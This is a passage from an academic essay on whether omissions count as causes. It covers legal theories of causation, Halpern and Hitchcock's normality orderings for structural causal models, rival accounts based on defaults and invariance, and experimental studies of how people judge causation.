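The question matters more for Moore, because his theory of legal responsibility gives causation a central place. If omissions cause nothing, a parent who negligently lets a child starve doesn't cause the child's death. Moore still wants to hold the parent liable, so he needs a second ground, which is that the death counterfactually depended on the omission. Schaffer (2012), in *Disconnection and Responsibility*, objects that this makes responsibility disjunctive, since you are responsible either because you caused the harm or because of something that isn't causation. If Moore allowed absences to be causes, causation would be a sufficient ground in both kinds of case.

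Having two grounds isn't absurd in itself. The greater difficulty is that Moore's distinction wrongly counts too many ordinary killings as non-causal. Shooting someone through the heart kills them by double prevention, so Moore seems forced to say that it doesn't cause their death. Stark reports Moore's answer that the shot and the death are so close that we may "get sloppy" and call the relation causation. Moore also calls some double preventions "near-causes", but can't explain what makes them so. Alec Walen, another legal philosopher, replied that the sloppiness isn't excusable, because we can separate the steps between the shot and the death.

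### Omissions in criminal law

Stark argues against Andrew Simester, whose theory of causation in criminal law tries to include omissions. For Simester, direct causation is a chain of physical reactions that a forensic scientist could trace. He adds indirect causation for cases like one from New Zealand, in which a man assaulted a woman and left her helpless on a beach below the tide line, where she drowned. The man didn't cause the tide, but what happened was foreseeable enough for the law to treat him as a cause of her death. Omissions fit neither category, so Simester calls them a third strand of causation. Stark asks why we should call them causation at all, when the law could simply hold people responsible for breaching a duty to act.

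Stark doesn't think the way people talk settles whether omissions and actions are causes in the same sense. In one case he discusses, a baby drowned after his mother left him in the bath while she sent a message. A headline said that she had killed him, but she had also acted, by running the bath, putting him in it and leaving the room. A cleaner test is a father who comes home, sees his child struggling in a bath where the nanny has left her, and does nothing. Stark expects more disagreement about whether the father caused the death or only failed to prevent it, though he admits he has no evidence for this. He doesn't put much trust in the courts either. In an English case of 1893, the judge said that a woman's neglect had at least hastened a death, but left open whether it had caused it.

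The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that omissions matter causally because we know we can intervene in what is already going on. If a gardener was supposed to look after some flowers, "lack of water" isn't a satisfying answer to why they died. Stark replies that this may show only that the gardener is responsible, or that his omission is part of the explanation, as Beebee would say.

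Stark does find the argument from double prevention persuasive. If shooting someone through the heart doesn't cause their death, the concept of causation is useless to criminal law. So some absences must be causes, or at least part of the physical account of how an act causes a result. But then they belong within Simester's direct causation, not in a separate strand. Simester accepts in a footnote that shooting someone through the heart is a case of causation, and says that a full account would take another book.

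This argument works for the shooting case, but it doesn't apply to the father by the bath. The missing oxygen in the shooting is a step between somebody's action and a death, whereas the father performed no such action. Stark says that some omissions may be causes and others not, which leaves open the cases in which the law most needs an answer.

Stark also disputes Simester's claim that one person's omission can never relieve another of causal responsibility. Suppose an attacker cuts a victim with a knife, and the wound becomes infected. The doctor on duty is the victim's sworn enemy and refuses to give antibiotics, which would have saved him. Let A = 1 if the attacker cuts him, R = 1 if the doctor treats him, and V = 1 if he dies. Then

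V = A × (1 − R),

with A = 1, R = 0 and V = 1. Setting A to 0 saves the victim, and so does setting R to 1, so both the attack and the doctor's omission are causes of his death. Simester agrees that both are causes. He adds that failing to break a causal chain can't be a way of breaking it, so the attacker remains responsible, subject to questions about his state of mind and any defence.

Stark thinks this last step skips a question. Even if the attack is a cause of the death, the law may still ask whether to hold the attacker responsible for it, given what the doctor did. German criminal law asks these two questions separately, and Stark would like English law to do so too. He doesn't expect this to relieve many attackers of responsibility for the death. Lawyers use "omission" only where there was a duty to act. When a stabbed woman refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons and died,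 she broke no legal duty, so her refusal was not an omission in this sense. It is also easy to foresee that a doctor might simply forget to give an antidote.

The same separation matters outside the law. Someone who holds a child under water and someone who watches a child drown when they could easily lift her out are both but-for causes of a death in the obvious models. It doesn't follow that they are equally to blame. The models don't represent intentions or how much a person may be asked to do for others. You could think that omissions are causes and still hold that killing is worse than letting die, because allowing a death can be a way of causing it. Moore, by contrast, holds that omissions are never causes but that people can deserve punishment for them.

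## Ranking possibilities by how normal they are

No definition that uses only equations and actual values can distinguish Billy's omission from Putin's. The same difficulty arises in distinguishing between pairs of stories, and it has persuaded many theorists that a model needs something besides its equations.

### Same equations, different judgments

The best-known pair is the forest fire and the antidote that the bodyguard put in the king's unpoisoned coffee. Let A = 1 if the assassin adds poison, G = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and K = 1 if the king survives. He dies only if there is poison and no antidote, so

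K = max(1 − A, G),

with A = 0, G = 1 and K = 1. If we write N for 1 − A, so that N = 1 means "no poison", the equation becomes K = max(N, G). This is the equation for the forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started, FF = max(L, MD), with different letters. The actual values match too, since all the variables are 1.

The 2005 definition makes the match a cause of the fire. The same reasoning makes the antidote a cause of the king's survival, since if there had been poison, he would have lived only with the antidote. Most people accept the verdict about the match but reject the one about the antidote. The 2015 definition also fails to separate the two, because it makes each of them part of a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism.

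The equations for Bertha's acid also have the same form as those for a case in which two bodyguards want to look like heroes. One puts an antidote in their employer's drink, and the other adds poison only after seeing the antidote go in. The employer lives. If we hold the poison fixed, he would have died without the antidote, so the antidote is a cause of his survival under the HP definition. The same reasoning makes Barry's failure to water the plant a cause of its death, even though Bertha was waiting with the acid. But many people deny that the antidote saved the employer, because without it he would never have been in danger.

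### Halpern's ranks

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change what was exceptional and leave the routine alone. Halpern gives the example of someone who leaves work at 5:30 as usual but gets home at 6:10 instead of 6:00 because of unusually bad traffic. Leaving at 5:20 might also have gotten them home on time, but people blame the traffic.

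In 2008, Halpern turned this observation into a rule. For him, a world is a complete assignment of values to the variables. Every world has a rank, normally a whole number, and less likely worlds have higher ranks. Rank 0 is for reasonably likely worlds, rank 1 for somewhat likely ones, and rank 2 for quite unlikely ones. Under the rule, a witness counts only if its rank is no higher than the actual world's. Halpern considered requiring a lower rank, but then no vote would be a cause of a 6–5 election result if every pattern of votes were equally normal.

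In the coffee example, Halpern supposes that people typically add neither poison nor antidote. Worlds with neither have rank 0, those with one have rank 1, and those with both have rank 2. These ranks don't support his conclusion that the antidote isn't a cause. He argues that the witness contains poison and is therefore less normal than the actual world. But the witness has only poison and the actual world has only the antidote, so both have rank 1 and normality doesn't rule the witness out. To exclude it, we would have to rank poisoning as less normal than adding an antidote.

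Halpern also applies the ranking to the hospital with a hundred doctors, where doctor 1 is in charge of a patient and forgets to treat him. The worlds that matter have these ranks:

- rank 0: no doctor is in charge of the patient, and none treats him;
- rank 1: one doctor is in charge and treats him;
- rank 2: one doctor is in charge, and nobody treats him;
- rank 3: one doctor is in charge, and a different one treats him.

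The actual world has rank 2. If doctor 1 had treated the patient, the rank would have been 1, so doctor 1's omission is a cause of the patient's still being sick. If doctor 7 had stepped in, the rank would have been 3, so doctor 7's omission seems not to be a cause. But the world where doctor 7 is in charge and treats the patient has rank 1, so it can still serve as a witness under the 2005 definition. The 2015 definition again excludes that witness.

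### A partial ordering

Halpern and Hitchcock replace the numbers with an ordering. They write s ⪰ t if world s is at least as normal as world t, s ≻ t if s is more normal than t, and s ≡ t if they are equally normal. Some pairs of worlds may be incomparable, meaning that we aren't prepared to rank them at all, even as equally normal.

They offer rough guidelines for building the ordering. If some variables have more typical values in world s than in world t, and none have less typical ones, then s ≻ t. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, they are incomparable unless we have a special reason to give one respect more weight. We also assume that variables typically obey their equations. "Typical" is about as broad as McGrath's "normal".

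Something now counts as a cause only if its witness is at least as normal as the actual world. This solves the antidote problem without ranking poisons against antidotes. The actual world contains an atypical antidote and the witness contains atypical poison, so the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote isn't a cause. In the forest fire, the witness has neither lightning nor a dropped match, which makes it more normal than the actual world, so the lightning and the match are still causes. The assassin's failure to add poison has the same witness as the antidote, so it isn't a cause of the king's survival either. Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this especially counterintuitive, and the antidote would have protected him if the assassin had added poison.

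For the two scheming bodyguards, we need to rank the ways the poison could depend on the antidote by how typical they are. Most typically, the second bodyguard would never add poison. Adding it only after the antidote is less typical, and adding it regardless is least typical. The witness requires the second bodyguard to add poison regardless, so it isn't at least as normal as what happened, and the antidote isn't a cause. Barry's omission is still a cause, because the witness requires only that Bertha leave the acid alone, which is more typical than her actual plan.

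The ordering can also grade causes. A candidate cause may have several witnesses. Halpern and Hitchcock expect us to be more willing to call it a cause the more normal its best witness is compared with its rivals' best witnesses. They think this is why people usually name only one cause even when an outcome depends on many things.

### The neighbour and the flowers

Halpern and Hitchcock use the ordering to represent the disagreement about whether omissions are causes. Their example is the neighbour who didn't water a homeowner's flowers in hot, dry weather. Let H = 1 if the weather is hot, W = 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D = 1 if they die. The equation is

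D = H × (1 − W).

Three worlds matter, written here in the order (H, W, D):

- the actual world, (1, 0, 1);
- the cool world, (0, 0, 0), which is the witness for the hot weather;
- the watered world, (1, 1, 0), which is the witness for the neighbour's omission.

Without an ordering, the heat and the omission are both causes. Different orderings then give the different positions that philosophers have taken.

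| Position | Ordering | Is the neighbour's omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | No |
| Omissions are always causes | cool ≡ watered ⪰ actual | Yes, as much as the heat |
| Omissions are secondary causes | cool ≻ watered ⪰ actual | Yes, but less than the heat |
| Omissions are causes only if they break a norm | watered ⪰ actual if there was a norm; actual ≻ watered if not | Only if there was a norm |

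Someone who thinks omissions are never causes, such as Beebee or Moore, treats not acting as more normal than acting. The watered world is then less normal than the actual one, so it can't serve as a witness. Dowe and Hall, who give omissions a lesser status, accept the watered world as a witness but rank the cool world as more normal.

Lewis thinks omissions are causes in the full sense. To represent his view, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest an ordering much like Dowe's, but with a smaller gap between the cool world and the watered one. However, an ordering only ranks worlds by normality and doesn't measure the gaps between them. To make the omission as good a cause as the heat, Lewis needs the two worlds to be equally normal. He also has to treat worlds where anyone else who could have helped does the watering as equally normal, so he ends up with many causes.

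On McGrath's view, the world where the flowers are watered is at least as normal as the actual world if the neighbour promised to water them, had a standing agreement with their owner to do so, or perhaps saw them wilting and could easily have helped. Otherwise it is less normal. So McGrath and Beebee could use the same ordering for a neighbour who had no reason to water the flowers, and would disagree only about one who had a reason.

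### Billy, Maggie and Putin

The same method separates Billy from Putin. Write the worlds in the order (B, P, D). Neither of them waters the plant, so the actual world is (0, 0, 1). The witness for Billy's omission is (1, 0, 0), and the witness for Putin's is (0, 1, 0). Since Billy promised, B = 1 is the typical value for him, while P = 0 is the typical value for Putin. The guidelines then give

(1, 0, 0) ≻ (0, 0, 1) ≻ (0, 1, 0).

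Billy's witness is more normal than what happened, so his omission is a cause. Putin's witness is less normal, so his isn't.

Suzy's sister Maggie, who came by the house but had promised nothing, fits in between. If watering the plant would have been exactly as normal for her as not watering it, her witness is as normal as the actual world but less normal than Billy's. Her omission is therefore a cause, but not as good a cause as his. A list of allowable settings couldn't capture this difference in degree.

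In this model, unlike one without a variable for Putin, we can say that his omission was not a cause and that the plant would have lived if he had watered it. Disallowing every setting in which Putin waters the plant gave the same two answers, but if he did water it, the actual world would be a disallowed setting. The ordering avoids this problem. The actual world would be (0, 1, 0), the witness would be the more normal (0, 0, 1), and Putin's watering would be a cause of the plant's survival.

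But suppose Billy keeps his promise. The actual world is now (1, 0, 0), and the only witness for his watering is (0, 0, 1), in which he breaks his promise and the plant dies. That world is less normal than the actual one, so on this account his watering isn't a cause of the plant's survival, which seems plainly wrong.

A referee raised this kind of worry with Halpern and Hitchcock, who reply that the equations already record everything the outcome depends on, and that the concept of actual causation is useful partly because it is selective. This may explain why nobody would bother to mention that Billy's watering kept the plant alive, but it doesn't explain why the claim should be false, and hardly anyone would deny it. McGrath complained that Lewis could explain only why people don't mention Putin-like causes, when in fact people deny that they are causes. Halpern and Hitchcock's theory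 has the opposite problem, because it counts as false a claim that people merely don't mention.

Halpern's 2008 paper gets the right answer in a similar case, where the doctor in charge does treat the patient. His witness is a world in which no doctor is in charge and nobody treats the patient, which is perfectly normal. We could likewise imagine that Billy never made a promise. But if we may change who is in charge to find this witness, we may also put doctor 7 in charge, and then doctor 7's omission becomes a cause again.

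### The unreliable neighbour

Suppose the neighbour promised to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable, so nobody expected it. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock whether the neighbour's record makes the omission less of a cause, and whether people could then escape responsibility by acquiring a reputation for negligence.

They suspect that the neighbour is no less to blame morally, but that people may be less inclined to call the neighbour's omission a cause, because they will assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing someone unreliable. The ordering can represent this if the model includes a variable for whether the homeowner asks somebody reliable instead. A world in which the homeowner does so and the flowers live is quite normal, so it is a good witness for the homeowner's omission, which becomes a rival cause.

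How to rank the watered world itself is less clear. Watering is normal for the neighbour given the promise, but abnormal given the record. When considerations of typicality conflict like this, the guidelines suggest treating the worlds as incomparable. But a witness must be at least as normal as the actual world, so the watered world can't be a witness if the two are incomparable, and the neighbour's omission isn't a cause. This lets negligent people avoid being counted as causes, as Livengood worried. McGrath avoids this result in the case of Larry, the habitual liar, by letting the violation of a single standard make an omission a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock could avoid it by giving the promise priority over the record, but that would be a substantive claim about causation that the formalism gives no reason to make.

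### Is causation still objective?

If promises and policies help determine what caused what, causation may seem to be partly up to us. McDonald objects that causation isn't a feature of reality independent of minds and language if it depends on rules such as who may borrow pens from a department office. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that on their account actual causation is subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, dependent on context and vague. They say actual causation is "the wrong place to look for objectivity". Once we have chosen suitable variables, the equations are correct or incorrect regardless of anyone's values. Judgments of actual causation come later and help us assign responsibility.

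They also cite a suggestion by Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe that these judgments identify good targets for intervention. Suzy's next plant is more likely to survive if she finds a more reliable friend than if she writes to Putin. A concept with this purpose should be sensitive to what people are supposed to do.

Lewis also starts with an objective pattern of dependence and lets practical interests select some causes over others. Halpern and Hitchcock say they differ from him only over whether to call the whole pattern "actual causation" or just the selected part. This choice affects which ordinary claims are true, so the dispute isn't merely verbal. When Suzy says that Putin's omission didn't cause her plant's death, she is wrong according to Lewis and right according to Halpern and Hitchcock.

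Franz Huber's *Structural Equations and Beyond* (2013) takes the worry more seriously. Huber writes that adding a partly subjective kind of normality to objective causal laws "flies in the face" of the apparent objectivity of actual causation, and proposes a theory of counterfactuals that unifies the two. Halpern and Hitchcock prefer to keep them separate, so the ordering doesn't affect which counterfactuals are true. This is an advantage in Putin's case, because people who disagree about what is normal can still agree that the plant would have survived if he had watered it.

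The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes another view, with roots in Hart and Honoré's work on the law, on which one thing causes another only relative to a set of default states. This view has the same drawback as making causation relative to a model, since people who assume different defaults no longer contradict each other about the neighbour.

### Does the ordering explain anything?

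Because the framework can reproduce four incompatible positions, it may not support any of them. Halpern and Hitchcock intended this flexibility, and leave it to philosophers and psychologists to decide what should influence the ordering of possibilities and what actually does. They add that modellers must justify their ordering, just as they must justify their choice of variables.

The orderings probably do not capture why people hold these positions, though. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, points out that Moore has no reason to think that absences are generally more normal than events. Breathing is more common than not breathing, and law and morality require us to help people whose lives are in danger. Moore and Beebee deny that omissions are causes because of what they think causation is. An ordering that ranks inaction as most normal produces their verdict about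 the flowers but does not represent their reason for it.

In *Causal Models and Default*, Nappo (2016) argues that Halpern's ranking is unclear, faces counterexamples, and predicts conflicting intuitions in cases where our judgments are firm. Larry's case may be one of these, since the standards for what he is supposed to do conflict, but McGrath has no doubt that Larry's broken promise caused the plant's death.

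Still, the framework constrains theorists, because anyone who adopts an ordering has to accept its consequences in other cases. Some of these are unwelcome, such as the verdict about Billy's successful watering. The flexibility becomes a problem only if a theorist may choose a new ordering for each story.

### Blanchard and Schaffer's case against defaults

Blanchard and Schaffer think we can do without defaults. In their 2017 paper, according to Fischer, they call defaults nearly a "free parameter" that lets a theorist "hand-write the result she wants". They have three main objections. Defaults are unnecessary, because better models solve the same problems. They are unclear, because they rest on many standards that can conflict. And they are psychologically implausible, because the influence of norms on people's judgments looks like a bias that interferes with a norm-free concept of causation.

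Their best example of an unnecessary default is the antidote case, to which they add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. If we call it R, the equations are

R = A × G and K = max(1 − A, R),

with R = 0, since there was no poison to neutralise. To make the antidote a cause under the 2005 definition, we have to suppose that the assassin added poison. But clause (b) lets R return to its actual value of 0, and then the king dies even with the antidote. The antidote is therefore not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock concede in a footnote that this solution is arguably preferable to their own. It isn't quite the same, however. With R held at 0, the king would have died if the assassin had added poison, so her omission now becomes a cause of his survival.

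Adding a variable of this kind doesn't help with the Putin case. For such cases, Blanchard and Schaffer rely on the rule about serious possibilities that Hitchcock suggested. In their example, neither a gardener nor the Queen of England waters some flowers. They say we can easily imagine the gardener doing it, but not the Queen, so no apt model has a variable for her.

Fischer replies that this only moves the problem. Suppose someone oddly believes that watering the flowers is the Queen's job, not the gardener's. By Blanchard and Schaffer's rule, this person should build a model in which only the Queen's omission is a cause. The questionable opinion about norms still affects the verdict, and now it affects the choice of variables too. Which possibilities we take seriously seems to depend on the same ideas about normality that Blanchard and Schaffer found unclear.

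Fischer accepts many of their criticisms but has a different argument for defaults. If somebody leaves Putin out of a model, we can't tell whether they mistakenly think that his watering the plant wouldn't have saved it or just think that it wasn't his job, which is an opinion about norms. If everyone has to include the variable and state their defaults separately, we can see which kind of disagreement it is.

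This matters more in Fischer's main example, the dispute over search and rescue missions in the Mediterranean. Frontex, the European border agency, reported in 2017 that rescue missions close to Libya were encouraging riskier crossings, which it linked to the rising number of deaths. The research group Forensic Oceanography disputed this, pointing to other causes such as a shortage of seaworthy vessels. It also described the charities' missions as replacing state-led rescues that the EU and its member states had cut back at the end of 2014. On this view, rescue is the default and failing to provide it is the deviation. A model with variables for the missions and the other suspected causes would let both sides separate their disagreements about the facts from their disagreements about what Europe is supposed to do.

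### Two revolvers

Even if defaults are legitimate, they may not identify which omissions are causes. Vaassen gives two counterexamples involving revolvers, one to the claim that only abnormal absences are causes and the other to McGrath's proposal that the missing event must be a normal way of preventing the outcome.

An absence doesn't have to be abnormal to be a cause. The hammer of a single-action revolver is cocked by hand, and the sear then blocks it from falling. Pulling the trigger only moves the sear out of the way. The absence of blocking is a step between the trigger pull and the shot, and it seems to be a cause of the shot. But this absence is normal, both because most guns are uncocked most of the time, so their sears aren't blocking anything, and because a sear is supposed to release the hammer when someone pulls the trigger.

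This case is not a counterexample to McGrath's proposal. If something had prevented the shot in a normal way, the shooter would probably not have pulled the trigger, and the sear would have kept holding the hammer. The sear is therefore a normal way for the shot to be blocked.

In a double-action revolver, pulling the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it. The sear can prevent the shot only if the gun malfunctions after cocking the hammer, which isn't normal. McGrath's proposal therefore implies that the sear's not blocking the hammer isn't a cause of the shot, although it plays the same role as in the other gun. A defender might say that a stuck sear is at least the most normal malfunction. Vaassen answers that we could make the sear the most reliable part of the gun without changing anyone's judgment about what caused the shot.

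Halpern and Hitchcock's rule has the same problem. For the single-action gun, the 2005 definition lets us use a witness in which nobody pulls the trigger and the sear stays in place, which is normal enough. For the double-action gun, every witness requires a malfunction, so the released sear isn't a cause. Treating the gun's initial state as the default, which Halpern and Hitchcock also allow, wouldn't help, because the sear of an uncocked gun isn't blocking the hammer.

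Vaassen allows that further work on these theories might account for the revolvers, or that people might not count the missing obstruction as a cause. The second reply would leave a gap in the causal chain from the trigger to the shot. Neither revolver shows that norms are irrelevant to the cases of Billy and Putin, since a rule could apply to what people fail to do without applying to the parts of a gun. But a theory with separate rules for people and mechanisms would lose much of the generality that McGrath wanted.

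### Invariance instead of normality

The philosopher James Woodward has suggested a way to distinguish between omissions without starting from norms. He calls a causal relationship invariant to the extent that it would still hold if background conditions changed. Shooting someone through the heart at close range would kill them in almost any weather and whatever their income. If you drop a piece of paper from a tall building, where it lands depends on your dropping it, but it would have landed somewhere else if the wind had been slightly different.

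In *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, Woodward applies this to absences. If someone locks you in a room without food, the lack of food will kill you under almost any conditions, and people readily call it the cause of your death. Woodward would not have written a certain paragraph if a large meteor had hit him five minutes earlier, but few people would say the meteor's absence caused the paragraph. This dependence is fragile, since a phone call could have interrupted his train of thought and led him to write different words.

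Thomas Blanchard, in *Invariance and Causation by Absence*, asks whether normality alone could explain these judgments. Lacking food is abnormal and not being hit by a meteor is normal, so both theories give the same answers. In reply, Woodward proposes separating them with a case where hunger was common, such as the Soviet famine of the 1930s. He suspects that people would be just as willing to say that lack of food caused those deaths. This test works only if "normal" means frequent, and McGrath could answer that people are supposed to have food even when most don't.

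Blanchard also connects the two theories to different purposes. If causal judgments help us find relationships we can rely on elsewhere, they should favour invariance, and if they identify what we ought to change, they should favour abnormal causes. Woodward agrees and thinks we make both kinds of judgment. Normality matters more when we select "the" cause from several factors, as when we blame a match and not the oxygen, while invariance matters more in cases such as the two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Three experiments in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo, 2018) provide some support for the influence of invariance in general.

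Invariance can distinguish Billy from Putin if Billy usually keeps his promises. The plant's fate depends on Billy in nearly all circumstances, because Putin practically never waters strangers' plants. It depends on Putin only in the rare cases when Billy fails to water it. But if we replace Billy with Larry, who never waters anything, the plant's fate depends on Putin just as reliably as on Larry. To get the usual verdict that Larry's omission caused the plant's death and Putin's didn't, we have to give weight to circumstances in which Larry keeps his word, however unlikely they are.

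Knobe raises this general problem in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*. Nobody can check a relationship against every possible change, so which changes do people consider? His example is Samantha, whose genes give her dark skin and who can't read because a racist society denied her an education. Her illiteracy depends on her genes, but most people would refuse to call the genes its cause, because the dependence would disappear without the racism. They think of that possibility even if they consider it extremely improbable. Knobe and his colleagues find that the probability of thinking about a possibility x is roughly proportional to

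F(x) × e^(V(x)/t),

where F(x) is how frequent the person believes x to be, V(x) is how good they think it would be, and t is a parameter that controls how much value matters. A possibility can therefore come to mind because it is common or because it would be good. Larry's keeping his promise is in the second group.

Woodward agrees that values influence which changes people consider, but says that whether a relationship would survive a particular change is an objective matter. The plant would in fact no longer depend on Putin if Larry kept his promise. But whether this should count against Putin's omission as a cause depends on why we are considering that possibility when Larry was never going to keep his promise, and the obvious reason is that he ought to have kept it.

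## What people judge in experiments

The arguments about Billy and Putin rely heavily on what people would say, which philosophers have often had to guess. Beebee guessed that few people would blame the lack of a cow for the death of some orchids, and Stark had no evidence for his prediction about the father beside the bath. Psychologists and experimental philosophers test guesses like these by giving people short stories and asking whether an omission caused the outcome.

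### Do people count absences as causes?

An early experiment suggested that people don't readily accept absences as causes. Livengood and Machery (2007), in *The Folk Probably Don't Think What You Think They Think*, told participants about Susan, a good climber who climbs a rope to the rafters in gym class. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the rope's not breaking caused her to reach the rafters. The mean was 2.73, so participants tended to disagree. In another version, the rope is old and worn, and Susan wonders whether it will hold her. The mean was 3.06, which wasn't significantly different.

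Susan wouldn't have reached the rafters if the rope had broken, so the rope's not breaking is a but-for cause, and therefore a cause under every version of the HP definition. Theories that add normality do better here. A rope is supposed to hold, so the world where it breaks is less normal than what happened and can't serve as a witness. The worn rope is a harder test because it might well have broken, but even a worn gym rope is supposed to hold.

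The rope is also an odd example of an omission, because nobody failed to do anything. People seem quite comfortable with absences as causes when they reason about illness. *Much Ado About Nothing* (2021), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes an experiment with made-up medical conditions. Participants learned that not having X causes Y and that having Y causes Z, and were asked what followed, if anything. On their own, 66% concluded that not having X causes Z. So people don't reject all absences as causes, and we need to know which ones they accept.

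### Pens, wires and red lights

The best-known evidence that norms affect causal judgments comes from Knobe and Fraser's 2008 study of actions. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors may not, but both usually do, despite her repeated emails to the professors. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

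On a scale from −3 to 3, the mean rating was 2.2 for the claim that Professor Smith caused the problem and −1.2 for the claim that the assistant did. In *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues give these means as 5.2 and 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the two scales are aligned, their figure is one point lower for the professor and the same for the assistant. Sytsma and colleagues later repeated the study and found a weaker effect.

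The problem would not have occurred if either person had left a pen, so the two actions play the same role in the equations. They don't differ in frequency either, since professors routinely take pens. The remaining difference is that the rule allows one action and forbids the other.

The rule can also be about how a machine is supposed to work. In another study that Clarke and colleagues describe, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery, but both do, and the machine short-circuits. Participants tended to agree that the red wire's touching the battery caused this (4.9 out of 7) and to disagree about the black wire (2.7).

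Clarke and colleagues then tested omissions as well as actions. In their scenario, two cars approach an intersection. Greta has a green light, and Rachel has a red light but isn't paying attention. Neither stops, and they collide. The researchers asked only whether each driver's conduct was "one of the causes", to make it easy for people to accept several. Participants, recruited online, answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

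| Version of the collision | Participants | Mean for Rachel | Mean for Greta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | 587 | 5.96 | 3.30 |
| Rewritten to separate acting from not acting | 197 | 6.03 | 3.48 |
| Participants consider "the physics of the situation" | 81 | 5.71 | 4.62 |

In the first version, some participants also read that many things were causes of the collision. Others read this and also that the collision wouldn't have happened if, for example, Greta hadn't driven into the intersection. Neither addition made a detectable difference. This is good evidence that people can be told that an outcome depended on someone and still deny that the person's conduct was a cause, which McGrath had only claimed about Alice.

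The physics version had a larger effect. In it, a physics student says that Rachel is legally to blame but that, considering the physics, Greta's driving into the intersection was also one of the causes. The mean rating for Greta then rose above the midpoint of the scale. Beebee had expected some people to concede the point if pressed. But the student had just told participants the answer, so some may have deferred to the student. This version also asked about Greta's driving rather than about an omission.

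### A colleague and a stranger

Greta was driving one of the cars, so her case isn't much like Putin's. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) uses a closer case. Janet and Kate both fail to put oil in a machine called the K4 Magnum, and it breaks down. In one version, adding the oil is Janet's job and nobody expects Kate to do it. In the other, Kate is the backup. Participants said whether each woman's omission caused the breakdown.

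When Kate was the backup, 95% of the 37 participants said yes about Janet and 92% said yes about Kate. When nobody expected Kate to add oil, 96% of the 28 participants still said yes about Janet, but only 21% said yes about Kate. So people readily accept a plain failure to act as a cause if it was the person's job to act. They also accept two such failures as causes of the same outcome, and accepting the second doesn't make them less likely to accept the first. McGrath's account predicts these results.

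Kate's case is also the best evidence about whether people regard strangers as non-causes or only as weak causes. Participants rated their confidence in their answers, which the researchers converted to a scale from 1 (a very confident no) to 14 (a very confident yes). The scale measures how sure people are, not how much of a cause they think something is, so a low mean doesn't show that they thought of Kate's omission as a weak cause. When nobody expected her to act, the mean was 4.07 and the standard deviation was 4.64, which is very large for a mean so close to the bottom of the scale. We would get roughly these figures if about four in five people had been confident that her omission wasn't a cause and the rest had been confident that it was.

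Most people treat Kate's omission as no cause at all, though a minority treat it as a cause. The collision results are similar, with about 38% of participants in the first version agreeing at least slightly that Greta's conduct was one of the causes. None of these studies asked about anyone as remote as Putin. People are unlikely to be more willing to count his omission as a cause than the omission of someone who works with the machine, but we can only guess how large the minority who count it would be.

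Henne and colleagues found a similar effect with an invented sport called Bash Ball. Zach doesn't warn his teammate Harmon about an opponent, who then knocks Harmon out of the game with a ball. When the rules allowed Zach to talk to Harmon, 21 of 29 people said that Zach's silence caused Harmon to go out. When the rules forbade it, only 7 of 29 did. This is weaker evidence than the machine case, because the rule may change more than what is normal. Oil works in the machine no matter who adds it, but a team might be penalized for an illegal warning, so people may have been less sure that a warning would have kept Harmon in the game.

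Participants might also have misread the question as being about whose fault the breakdown was. To avoid this, Henne and colleagues tested people's memory, using a method that goes back to the psychologist Dedre Gentner. She found that people who read that Max "gave" Sam some money were more likely to remember the word as "paid" if the story had mentioned that Max owed it. Henne and colleagues had participants read that Kate's not putting oil into the machine "allowed" it to break down, and later asked them to fill in the missing verb. When Kate was the backup, 51 of 72 people (71%) wrongly remembered a form of "cause", compared with 31 of 64 (48%) when nobody expected her to act.

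The difference supports the survey results, and a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to have produced it. But nearly half of the second group also misremembered "allowed" as "caused", though only about a fifth of survey respondents had said that Kate's omission caused the breakdown. Some of that group may have been guessing at a common verb. Even so, the memory test gives less support than the survey to the idea that people firmly exclude such omissions as causes.

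Some languages have the same distinction in their vocabulary. Speakers of German, French, Italian and Polish would call it an omission if a friend didn't show up at a café as agreed, but they don't apply the word to everyone else who wasn't there. McGrath uses "omission" in a broader, philosophical sense that covers both. This may matter when researchers translate their questions, because a word that already implies an expectation could produce part of the effect that the story is meant to produce.

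### Are actions judged more harshly?

The collision experiments also compared actions with omissions and found almost no difference. In the second version, the mean rating was 6.08 for Rachel's turning left at a red light and 5.98 for her not stepping on the brakes. Clarke and colleagues wondered whether the broken traffic rule was hiding a preference for actions, so they ran another experiment, with 144 participants, in which a faulty traffic light showed green to both drivers. The mean was 4.24 for Rachel's driving into the intersection and 4.58 for her not stopping, not a significant difference. The mean for the fault in the light was 6.13.

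A driver who doesn't brake is still driving, however, so these omissions are mixed with action. Clarke and colleagues accept that a sharper contrast might have produced different judgments, and some evidence suggests it would. In *Omission bias*, a preregistered replication of a classic 1991 experiment, 313 participants compared harm through action with harm through omission. They rated the harmful actions as more causal and more intentional than the omissions, with small to medium effects (d between 0.21 and 0.58, where d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation).

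Reuter (2016) argues in *Is there really an omission effect?* that such comparisons are unfair. Most people judge it morally worse to bring about a harm than to let it happen, but the actions in these studies may break stricter rules than the omissions do. When Reuter made the rules equivalent, the moral difference disappeared, even if the person foresaw the harm and intended it. These were moral judgments, so they aren't direct evidence about causal ones. But they fit the collision results well, since Rachel breaks the same traffic law whether we describe her as turning left or as not braking.

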